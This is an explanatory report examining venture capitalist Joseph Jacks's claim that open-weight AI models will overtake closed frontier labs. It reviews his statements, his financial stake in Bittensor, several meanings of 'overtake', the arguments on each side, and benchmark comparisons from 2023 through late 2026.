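# Joseph Jacks's claim that open-weight AI models will overtake closed frontier labs

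## What has Joseph Jacks claimed, and what would count as overtaking?

Joseph Jacks is a venture capitalist and the founder of OSS Capital, a firm that invests in companies built around open-source software. In AI, he is known for predicting that open-weight models, which anyone can download, will match and then surpass the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to. Those companies are called frontier labs because they train models at or near the highest current level of capability. If he is right, their heavy spending will not keep them ahead.

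The published record of what Jacks has said is limited for such a broad prediction. Much of it is about business software, and much of the rest is about a single blockchain network. For several of his podcast appearances, the hosts published a list of topics but no transcript.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Training a language model produces a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers use the model through an app or pay to send it requests.

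Open-source AI is a stricter label than open-weight AI, and people disagree about how strict. It requires freedom to use the system for any purpose, plus enough information to study and modify it. Meta's Llama models are the usual example of the difference. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, people who download Llama can inspect its weights and change how it behaves, but they cannot see its training data, and Meta restricts what they may do with the model. Meta called Llama 2 open source anyway. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, accused the company of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions." Under the nonprofit's definition, an open-source license may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavor. The nonprofit also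 doubted that a term made for software fits a language model at all, since a model consists of several kinds of resources.

It later wrote a separate definition for AI. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026), a members' newsletter from November, shows that version 1.0 of that definition is still in place and that a new series of discussions is under way. Cliffipedia's *Open-source artificial intelligence*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, instead applies the freedoms to use, study, modify and share to every component of a system, including datasets.

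Licenses have also changed since the dispute over Llama 2. In 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software license. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed this as a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old." An Apache license on the weights sets out what people may do with them but does not require anyone to disclose the training data, so a model released under it can still fall short of the stricter definitions of open source. Open-weight is the sensible category for Jacks's prediction, because counting only fully open-source systems would exclude Llama, the model family he has discussed most visibly.

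### From Kubernetes to OSS Capital

Jacks came to AI from infrastructure software. He co-founded Kismatic, one of the first companies to build a business on Kubernetes, Google's open-source system for running applications across many machines. He also started KubeCon, the Kubernetes community's conference. In 2016 the software company Apprenda bought Kismatic, and Kismatic gave KubeCon to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. His next startup was unsuccessful, according to TechCrunch's 2024 profile *Joseph Jacks bets on open source startups*, but around the same time he began blogging about open-source companies. The blog led to OSS Capital, the fund he founded in 2018 as its only general partner, with no investing experience.

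The firm backs what Jacks calls commercial open source. According to *Lessons from Joseph Jacks*, Buteau's digest of Jacks's interviews and essays, the term means a business whose product depends on developing a core open-source technology, which excludes companies that merely use open-source tools. In an interview with Rometsch (2021), *OSS Capital's Vision for Open Source*, Jacks valued the whole category at about $220 billion and counted more than 50 such companies with over $100 million in revenue each.

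Jacks told TechCrunch that "OSS Capital does not invest in open source," and he agreed entirely with a software executive who had said that open source is not a business model. His portfolio includes open alternatives to well-known paid products, such as Cal.com for Calendly and Plane for Jira. He mostly funds "open core" companies, which let anyone inspect and run their central software for free and charge for hosting or for extra proprietary features, so even if his bet succeeds, the winners will keep something closed.

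### What he has said, and when

The earliest version of the thesis dates from October 2018, before anyone was selling access to a large language model. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source software will eat everything in its path* (2018) paraphrases Jacks as saying that open-source software would eat everything, a twist on the investor Marc Andreessen's line that software would eat the world. Jacks's quoted words were more measured. He saw more software companies becoming open-source software companies, and called this "a model that's happening by necessity." His evidence was a series of acquisitions, most recently IBM's $34 billion deal that week for the open-source company Red Hat. He also argued that open alternatives were breaking apart the big cloud providers' proprietary interfaces. Of his points in the interview, this one applies most easily to companies selling access to closed models.

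According to Buteau's digest of a 2018 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily, Jacks predicted, without giving dates, that infrastructure software would go open first and business applications next, and that consumer apps might take longer.

The record of Jacks's views on AI begins with an episode of the podcast Complete Tech Heads, *AI over-regulation will hold us back by CENTURIES*. Edwards took the title from a remark by Jacks. The listing is undated, but the episode is probably from before May 2024, because it belongs to the first season and a second-season episode covers Jan Leike's resignation as OpenAI's head of alignment that month. Edwards marked seven minutes of the episode as covering OpenAI and regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage, and about three minutes as covering the difference between open-source and open-weight AI. The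 title shows that Jacks thought heavy regulation would greatly hold back progress, but not whether he also thought that open models would win without it.

Jacks next took up the subject in Changelog's *Open is the way* (2024), a conversation of nearly two hours published on July 31, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. The hosts' description puts "open source" in quotation marks where it mentions Meta's release. Buteau's summary suggests that Jacks shared this reservation, arguing that weights are a different kind of artifact from source code, which complicates calling models such as Llama open source. This qualifies his own thesis, because much of the case for open-source software rests on thousands of programmers reading the code, finding faults and sending in corrections, and nobody can read a file of weights in that way.

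Changelog's links for the episode include Mark Zuckerberg's letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward." The forecasts in it are Zuckerberg's, and the link alone does not show that Jacks shares them.

Jacks made his clearest forecast in the TechCrunch profile, where he said that open core "will actually replace closed core SaaS companies," which rent software to customers over the internet. He had held this view since the fund began, and he summed it up in another variation on Andreessen: "open source is eating software faster than software is eating the world." He was talking about the market for business applications, and he didn't extend the forecast to OpenAI or its competitors in any of his quoted remarks there, although a frontier lab does resemble a closed-core SaaS company because it rents out software and keeps the essential part to itself. Jacks gave no percentage or date, but Sid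 Sijbrandij, the co-founder of GitLab, who runs a fund with a similar philosophy, told TechCrunch that open-core startups would make up 80% of venture-funded startups, though he conceded that this might take a long time.

From 2024 onward, Jacks's public statements on AI focus heavily on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for contributing AI work. Fortune (2025) described the problem it is meant to solve: major AI systems need so much computing power that only a few large companies have the capital to compete. The network consists of "subnets," each a separate market for one kind of work, such as collecting data or running models for customers. In Unchained's *Could Bittensor End Up Being the Only Crypto/AI Project That Matters?*, Jacks and his partner Sami Kassab explained why their firm had gone "all-in" on Bittensor. The episode ran for well over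 an hour and spent about two and a half minutes on how Bittensor could compete with the big AI companies. According to Unchained's summary, the partners believe the project could be transformative for both crypto and AI, which is an enthusiastic but vague claim.

In 2025 Jacks started a podcast about Bittensor, The TAO Pod, with the writer and investor James Altucher. The first episode comes closer than anything else in the record to a claim about capability. Its August 12 listing, *Will Bittensor be Bigger than Bitcoin?* (Altucher, 2025), describes the hosts discussing the network's potential to outpace Big Tech in achieving superintelligence. One timed topic is "Bittensor faster than Elon," a reference to Elon Musk's company xAI, and one takeaway is that decentralization could "potentially" produce human-level general AI sooner than centralized efforts. The listing does not show which host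 said any of this. The only sentence it attributes to Jacks is about money, and calls Bittensor the most expressive "language of value" in history.

Altucher's newsletters are bolder, but neither of the two that featured Jacks as guest of honor quotes him making a forecast. In *The Next Bitcoin—But for AI*, Altucher contrasted Musk's warehouse of 200,000 Nvidia chips with a group of pseudonymous developers who were "quietly doing the same thing" more cheaply. In *The Next OpenAI is Tokenized*, he wrote that the best AI model in the world might come from a cluster of anonymous machines earning TAO and not from Google's headquarters, under a heading that called this his own prediction.

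Jacks also posts on X as @JosephJacks_, but no page reproducing any post of his about Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek could be found, so this account of his claims relies on the interviews.

### His financial interest

Jacks stands to gain if people believe him. TechCrunch reported that his firm, OSS Capital, had made about 80 investments by 2024 from three funds of roughly $50 million each. According to Buteau, Jacks announced in January 2024 that the firm was committing $25 million to Bittensor, spread across grants, startups, long-term holdings and running parts of the network. TechCrunch reported that the firm had invested a combined $40 million in Bittensor, Parallel Studios and ResearchHub.

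The following year, Jacks also became an advisor to TAO Synergies, a Nasdaq-listed company that presents itself as a way to invest in the TAO token. The news report *TAO Synergies appoints Joseph Jacks as advisor for treasury strategy* (2025) identified him as chief executive of Latent Holdings, which manages two Bittensor subnets. James Altucher runs TAO Synergies' digital asset strategy, according to TAO Daily's *TAO Synergies Appoints JJ as Advisor to Digital Asset Treasury Strategy*. Both hosts of The TAO Pod therefore had a professional stake in the token they were discussing, and Altucher told his readers that he was buying it every month.

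Jacks's financial interest does not make his argument wrong. He was making the general case for open source in 2018, long before he had any TAO to promote, and investors usually put money behind what they sincerely believe. His interest matters most where he is on record as confident but has given no reasoning that others can check, as is the case with the race to superintelligence. The interest is also narrower than it first looks, because he has no reported stake in Meta, DeepSeek or Mistral, whose models have done the most to make his prediction plausible. He could still profit indirectly from their success, since a network that runs models for paying customers needs good models that it is free to run.

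### Three meanings of "overtake"

The strictest meaning of overtaking is a lead in capability, where the best open-weight model beats the best closed one on the same tests at the same date. This comparison can cover only models that the labs have released, so it favors open models if a closed lab is holding back a stronger model.

A weaker meaning is near-parity after a delay. Here the quantity to watch is the lag. Suppose that a closed model first reaches some score *x* on a benchmark at date *c(x)*, and that an open-weight model first reaches it at date *o(x)*. The lag is then

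lag(*x*) = *o(x)* − *c(x)*

If a closed model scores 60 in January and an open one reaches 60 in July, the lag at that score is six months. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* describes the same procedure in reverse, taking today's best open-weight score and looking back to find when the closed frontier was at that level. Open models have caught up when the lag reaches zero, and they have overtaken only when it turns negative. The gap in ability can grow even while the lag stays steady, because six months of progress is a bigger difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast.

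Finally, overtaking could be commercial, with open models taking a larger share of use or revenue regardless of which models score best. In July, Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that cheaper open models could take market share from OpenAI and Anthropic without driving them out, a contest more like Apple against Android than VHS against Betamax. The investor Tunguz observed that open models had never taken a clear lead and might not need one, since they can quickly copy what the closed labs invent and sell it for less. By his figures, the cheapest of them cost about 90% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

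At prices like that, open models' share of use can be much larger than their share of revenue. If they handled half of all AI work at a tenth of the closed price, they would collect about 9% of the revenue. Anyone who predicts that open models will win the market therefore has to specify whether they mean use or revenue. Revenue is an awkward measure under Jacks's own theory, because he argued in 2018 that open-source software always creates far more value than any one party can capture.

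His words best fit the commercial meaning. "Replace closed core SaaS companies" is about who gets the customers, although he was talking about business software. The only evidence that he predicted a lead in capability is the description of the 2025 podcast, which refers to potential, does not separate his views from Altucher's, and concerns one decentralized network. Progress by Meta or DeepSeek would therefore not support that prediction. He is not quoted as describing near-parity after a delay, the meaning for which researchers have the best measurements, or as predicting that open-weight models in general will pass those of the closed labs.

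None of his statements has a deadline either. Without one, a prediction that open source will eventually eat everything can't be shown wrong by any particular date. Dborin, who works for an AI company, gave readers a date they could check when he predicted in June 2026 that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. The closest Jacks has come is the horizon of more than ten years that he attached to the Bittensor commitment in January 2024. That runs past January 2034, but it describes how long he was prepared to wait for a return on the investment, and he did not offer it as the date by which open models would be ahead.

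## Why might open models overtake closed ones, and why might they not?

There are four main reasons to think open-weight models could overtake closed ones, and Jacks has given two of them. Since 2018 he has pointed to the history of open-source software, and since 2024 he has promoted Bittensor, in which he has a financial stake, as a way to pool computing power. Other people argue that a capability is cheaper to copy than to invent, and that some large companies profit from giving models away.

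### The software precedent

A fix to an open-source program is often only a few lines of code. Maintainers can read it, test it and add it to the next version, so one person's work improves the program for everyone.

Improvements to open-weight models are harder to combine than improvements to open-source software. A reader commenting on *Zuckerberg* (2024), an article by the Linux news site LWN about Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 letter on open-source AI, compared a model's weights to a compiled program, its training data to the source code, and its training procedure to the build instructions. By this comparison, people who download weights get the finished product without most of what went into making it. They can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, but this produces a separate variant. The original developer has no routine way to combine thousands of variants into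 one better model, and each new generation usually needs another expensive training run.

Closed labs may also now benefit more than open ones from having many users. When programmers use a closed model through a tool such as Claude Code, the company can learn from the tasks that go wrong. A developer whose model runs on other people's computers sees far fewer of these failures. Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* describes a cycle in which serious users produce data about failures, the data help train better models, and those models attract more serious users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this to be the first clear technical area where closed labs can dominate.

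Lambert nevertheless takes the software precedent seriously. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he argued that a fully open AI system would win by default, as open systems often have, but that nobody has built one. A modern AI product combines a model with tools, such as web search, and the software that connects them. Closed labs design these parts together, while an open model has to work with many setups. The precedent is therefore a better argument for a complete open system than for open weights alone.

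### Fast following and distillation

Open developers can learn from published research and from the closed models themselves. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects its answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The developer avoids much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model.

This narrows the lag but doesn't by itself produce a lead. If open developers need a time *d* to copy a closed model that reached the score *x* at date *c(x)*, their own model gets there at

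*o(x)* = *c(x)* + *d*

so the lag is *d*. If closed models reach 60 in January and 70 in July, a developer that takes four months to copy them will get there in May and November. Cutting the delay to one month moves those dates to February and August. The delay can shrink toward zero, but it can't become negative, because copying starts only once there is something to copy. To take the lead, an open developer has to reach a score that no closed model has reached, and at that point there is no stronger model to learn from. A developer might get past its teachers by combining what several of them do well or by adding training of its own, but the extra progress would then come from its own research and computing power.

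Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, made much the same argument to his staff in the summer of 2026. According to IT之家's *国内已知最大规模！消息称字节跳动正讨论训练超5万亿参数模型* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang opposed distillation because it copies what Claude can already do. He said a company that relied on it could keep getting closer to Claude but would find it very hard to move ahead. ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, about twice the size of the largest models from Alibaba and Moonshot, and one person there compared the plan to gambling.

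Distillation has limits even as a way to follow closed labs. Gradient Flow lists over-reliance on it and a shortage of chips among the things that hold Chinese developers back in coding. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation helps Chinese developers score well on benchmarks but is "not a panacea," and that new restrictions on it would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

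He also thinks it is getting harder. A developer training a chatbot could use the stronger model's complete answers as examples. Training an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, depends more on the simulated environments where it practices and the prompts that place it there. A lab can keep these private while selling access to the finished model.

Lambert sees only a small chance that open models will win on absolute performance. In Interconnects, he wrote that it could happen if an open developer made a scientific breakthrough and somehow kept it from the leading labs, or if progress stalled. He considers both very unlikely. Even a stall would mainly give followers time to catch up, and they would still need some advantage of their own to get ahead.

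Open models that copy closed ones can hurt closed labs commercially without surpassing them in capability. A closed lab can charge a premium only until a cheaper model can do the same job, and Gradient Flow argues that this is why OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into applications for fields such as law and healthcare. Copying therefore supports the commercial version of Jacks's prediction much better than the version about capability.

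### Sponsors that profit elsewhere

A company can afford to give a model away if it makes money from something people use alongside it. Economists call such products complements. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so free models can bring it more customers. Cloud companies such as Alibaba and Amazon can charge customers for the computers they run the models on.

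Google did something similar with its Android operating system and Chrome browser. In a 2011 essay that Lambert quotes, the investor Bill Gurley described both as "very expensive and very aggressive 'moats'" around Google's search business. Google gave away the software people used to reach its services but kept search and advertising closed.

Lambert thinks few AI companies have an equally good reason to be open, and he considers Nvidia the one clear case. People also commonly explained Meta's Llama as a way to make models cheap, but he points out that this strategy is hard to sustain when competing well costs billions of dollars.

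Meta's retreat from open models counts against Jacks's claim. In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI would spread the technology's benefits, keep a few companies from holding all the power, and be safer than the alternatives. Meta later set Llama aside. *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* (Siegler) recounts how the company brought in Alexandr Wang and his team from the data company Scale, spent billions on researchers and data centers, and adopted a closed approach. It never released Behemoth, a Llama model it had announced. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Cravath, lists Muse Spark in April 2026 as Meta's first major model since the reorganization. In June, *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) reported that Meta had pulled back from its open-source strategy.

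Later in 2026, Meta partly returned to open weights. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that some people can run on their own machines, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also published a new essay of about 7,000 words defending openness. Siegler judged that neither model was at the frontier. Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Watermelon, its next and much stronger model. Siegler guessed that if Watermelon proved competitive, Meta would keep it closed and use it to train a weaker open model.

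A company that sponsors open models is most tempted to stop sharing them just when they are about to overtake closed ones, which weakens the whole argument that sponsors will help open models win. While the company is behind, it loses little by giving its model away and may hurt its competitors. Once it has the best model, it could earn a great deal by selling access. Siegler doubts that Meta would be talking much about openness if it were in the lead. Nvidia is a partial exception, since it would still sell chips.

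Other sponsors can step in when one withdraws. Poolside, a $12 billion startup backed by Nvidia, refocused its whole business on open models in 2026, and its co-founder Eiso Kant told Dotan that this was the only ideological decision the company had made. Gradient Flow expects consortiums, governments and new labs to maintain a steady supply of open models. Lambert also expects new kinds of funding, but he predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight labs would run into financial trouble, possibly before the end of the year. He expected the effect on their progress to be visible three to nine months later.

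### Pooled computing

Bittensor pays strangers to improve a shared model, and its training subnets have found ways to incorporate outside contributions into the model's weights. TAO Daily's *Const on Building the "Monetary Computer" for AI*, based on an interview with co-founder Jacob Steeves, explains how the payments work. The network creates half a TAO every 12 seconds. Each subnet has its own token, which investors buy with TAO, and the new TAO goes to subnets in proportion to how much investors put in minus how much they take out. Within a subnet, participants called miners do the work, and validators score it to determine the miners' pay.

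That schedule produces 3,600 TAO a day. At the April 2026 price of $294 each, the new tokens for the entire network would be worth about $390 million a year. That same month, the Cravath newsletter reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had agreed to supply Meta with another $21 billion of computing capacity.

The largest language model that anyone has trained from scratch on Bittensor is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. The company Covenant AI coordinated the training on Subnet 3 using Gauntlet, a reward system that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) had introduced. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the procedure:

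1. Every participant starts the round with the same copy of the model and trains it for about 20 minutes on its assigned data.
2. The participant calculates how its weights have changed, compresses this update by a factor of more than 146 and uploads it.
3. A validator applies updates to the model and measures how much each one reduces its prediction error, or loss, on small samples of text. An update that helps more on random text than on the assigned text gets a negative score, because the participant may have copied someone else's work.
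4. The validator selects up to 20 updates, and everyone downloads them and applies their average.

If θ is the model's weights at the start of the round, Δ₁ to Δ_R are the *R* selected updates, each measured as the starting weights minus the trained ones, and α is the step size, the new weights are

θ_new = θ − α(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)/*R*

Sharing the updates took only about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of the time training. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The project expected each of them to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centers rather than home computers.

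The resulting model was well behind the leading models of March 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, though Lidin and colleagues did not test it against them. They compared it mainly with Llama 2, from 2023, and with K2, an open model of similar size from the research group LLM360. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, along with those of two other models trained over the internet.

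| Model | How it was trained | Parameters | Training data | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Bittensor, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 67.1% |
| Teutonic-I | Bittensor, open to anyone | 8.6 billion | Not disclosed | 75.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 32.7% |
| K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 65.5% |
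| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 65.6% |

Bittensor's matching of Llama 2 with about half as much training data was a technical achievement, but it came more than two years after Llama 2's release, and Llama 2 was itself behind the closed frontier. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimated that the run used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the technique was worth watching and might eventually produce many of the models that run on people's own devices.

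Covenant AI left Bittensor the next month. Its founder, Sam Dare, said the network's governance contradicted its commitment to decentralization, and the company accused Steeves of keeping authority over the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026).

Steeves replaced the Subnet 3 project with Teutonic, a contest in which miners try to improve the current best model and the winner collects the subnet's rewards. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes him promising to train a model with a trillion parameters. The first finished model, Teutonic-I, had 8.6 billion. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the leading model changed 203 times during the 70-day contest. Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on MMLU with about an eighth as many parameters, although its developers haven't documented the training data or any check for leaked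 test questions.

Larger projects on the network have not yet produced a finished model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a 110-billion-parameter model whose weights are still random. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that a developer on Chutes, another subnet, demonstrated training for a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines.

The best argument for pooled computing is that so much hardware exists outside any one lab. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that even the largest data centers held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. Training over the internet had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier training. But the largest internet-trained models had still used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models. Catching up would take five and a half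 years even if both trends continued, and Epoch AI concluded that this was unlikely to happen this decade. It also estimated that spreading a run across 10,000 locations could require six times as much computation for the same result.

Home computers could add to the pool. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained outside Bittensor over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Each machine held only part of the model, so no participant had all the weights. The researchers present this as a way to make open training pay for itself. But if the parts stayed separate, nobody could download the whole model, so it would not be open-weight.

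### Capability and spending

In the 2026 debate, Lambert predicts that open models won't keep up in every area, while Gradient Flow bets that they will absorb most of the money and computing power spent on AI worldwide. Despite their opposing headlines, both expect closed models to keep an advantage in difficult work such as coding, and open models to take over much of the routine work. Gradient Flow recommends using an expensive closed model to plan a job and check the results, and cheaper models for most of the steps in between.

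Gradient Flow also argues that open models give companies control. A company can run an open model on its own hardware, adapt it to its own data and keep using it whatever the supplier decides. The article cites the time the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model and Anthropic cut off access for everyone, which left European customers wondering whether they could rely on American models.

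Whether most of the spending would follow depends on volume. Lambert suggests that small open models can be 100 times cheaper than the best closed ones for repetitive tasks. At that price, they would have to handle more than 100 times as many tasks as the closed models to account for most of the spending. Gradient Flow expects lower prices to increase use so much that many customers' total bills rise, but it doesn't estimate how much use would grow.

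Much of that money might never reach the people who make open models. A company that runs a free model on rented computers pays the cloud provider, and the developer may get nothing. Lambert argues in Interconnects that only real revenue brings in further investment, so the long-term contest is more about economics than ability. Open models could do most of the world's AI work while their developers struggle to pay for the next generation.

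## How have open models fared against closed ones since 2023?

Open-weight models have come close to the best closed models twice, in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and in the second half of 2026 with two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Closed labs widened their lead after R1 and again after the original K3. The best open model now beats the leading closed ones on a few tests, but by most overall measures open models are still several months behind.

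### Releases and scores

No single test covers the whole period, because developers improve their models on a popular benchmark until the best ones all score near the top, and testers then move on to a harder one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the period into three eras and uses new tests for each. Within each era, it sets the best result to 100, scales the other results to match, and averages the tests.

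The table uses their averages up to January 2025. The figures for Kimi K3 come from its developer, Moonshot AI, in the launch announcement *Kimi K3* (2026). Those for the last three models come from Amazon (2026), which ran the test itself. DeepSWE tests software engineering.

| Open model | Released | Test | Open score | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Early-era average | 39.9 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75.7 |
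| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Early-era average | 86 | GPT-4o, 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Early-era average | 94.1 | GPT-4o, 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Reasoning-era average | 12.1 points below o1 | OpenAI o1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | DeepSWE | 67.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | DeepSWE | 77.9 | Claude Opus 5.5, 71.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | DeepSWE | 59.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 71.3 |
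| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | DeepSWE | 74.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 71.3 |

The results from 2023 and 2024 are dated, and the one for Llama 2 overstates how close it was to the best closed models. The comparison was with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI had been selling a stronger model, GPT-4, since March 2023.

Two well-known releases are missing because Cloutier and colleagues discuss them without giving a score. They credit Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, with building momentum toward GPT-4's level before GPT-4o set a higher standard. In 2025, by their account, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ended the excitement that DeepSeek-R1 had created.

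DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which was cheaper and faster than GPT-4 but not much smarter. OpenAI had already turned to models that reason at length before answering. It released a preview of the first of these, o1, in September 2024, three months before V3 came out.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what followed

DeepSeek's R1, a competitor to o1, started 12.1 points behind, a smaller gap than the 35.8 points between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. An updated R1 closed the remaining gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview.

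The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, and DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142.2 six weeks later. In December, DeepSeek's V3.2 was still slightly below o3, at 146.5.

Ordinary users saw less of a difference. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Tunguz found that open and closed models scored about the same for nearly a year after R1. He dates the closed labs' next jump to GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.

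### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later published the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). By the end of the month, Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that open-weight models could stand "toe-to-toe" with closed frontier ones.

Moonshot was more cautious, saying that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. K3 beat both on two of the eight coding tests in the announcement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 43.5 to Fable 5's 53.3.

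K3 did best in the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues, whose average for the current era put it above Fable 5. They still used Fable for their daily work. They explained that Anthropic had built better tools around its model, and that developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely resemble the test tasks.

The frontier moved again almost immediately. By late July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 first, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Blake (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22. That autumn, K3 scored 44 and Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks.

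On October 23, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 given much more of the later stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. It scored 55, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so high relative to the frontier before. The improvement was uneven. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through tasks on a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose only from 47% to 52%.

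Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, and K3.1 Pro fell to 46. The gap widened from 3 points to 12 because the firm had changed the tests.

K3.1 Pro was not yet open then either. The best model with downloadable weights scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Moonshot promised K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4, and Amazon listed the model among open-weight models on December 1.

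### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI's published scores show how the lag works out in practice, and how much it can depend on the score chosen.

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. Therefore

lag(151.6) = April 20, 2026 − November 18, 2025 = 153 days

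or about five months. K2.6 was also the first open model in these scores to pass 150, which GPT-5 had reached on August 7, 2025. Therefore

lag(150) = April 20, 2026 − August 7, 2025 = 256 days

or more than eight months. Two weeks before K2.6, a model called GLM-5.1 had missed 150 by less than a tenth of a point. Differences that small mean little, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A single crossing can therefore be misleading, and researchers usually average many of them.

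A short lag can also go with a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Both scored about 51 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, but Fable 5 was already at 60.

### How the estimates have changed

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall much further behind, because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. A later essay, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, replied that the gap seemed to be closing, and cited an Epoch AI estimate that the gap was about one year.

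Epoch AI's later estimates of the lag were much shorter. In October 2025 it put the average at three months, or 7 points on its index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) reported four months and 8 points. This small increase came before K3.

The gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index has both widened and narrowed. The January figures come from *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and the April ones from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

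| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| April 30 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| June 17 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| October 23 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

The firm revised its tests several times during the year, so a one-point gap does not mean the same thing throughout. The table is better evidence that the gap persisted than that it grew or shrank.

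Cloutier and colleagues see a clearer trend. By their count, open models have taken about half as long in each era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. They needed eight and a half months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the current era of AI agents. But open developers can get faster at matching an era's first model without getting closer to the newest closed one, because closed labs keep releasing models. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in this era, and at that rate almost three come out in 4.8 months.

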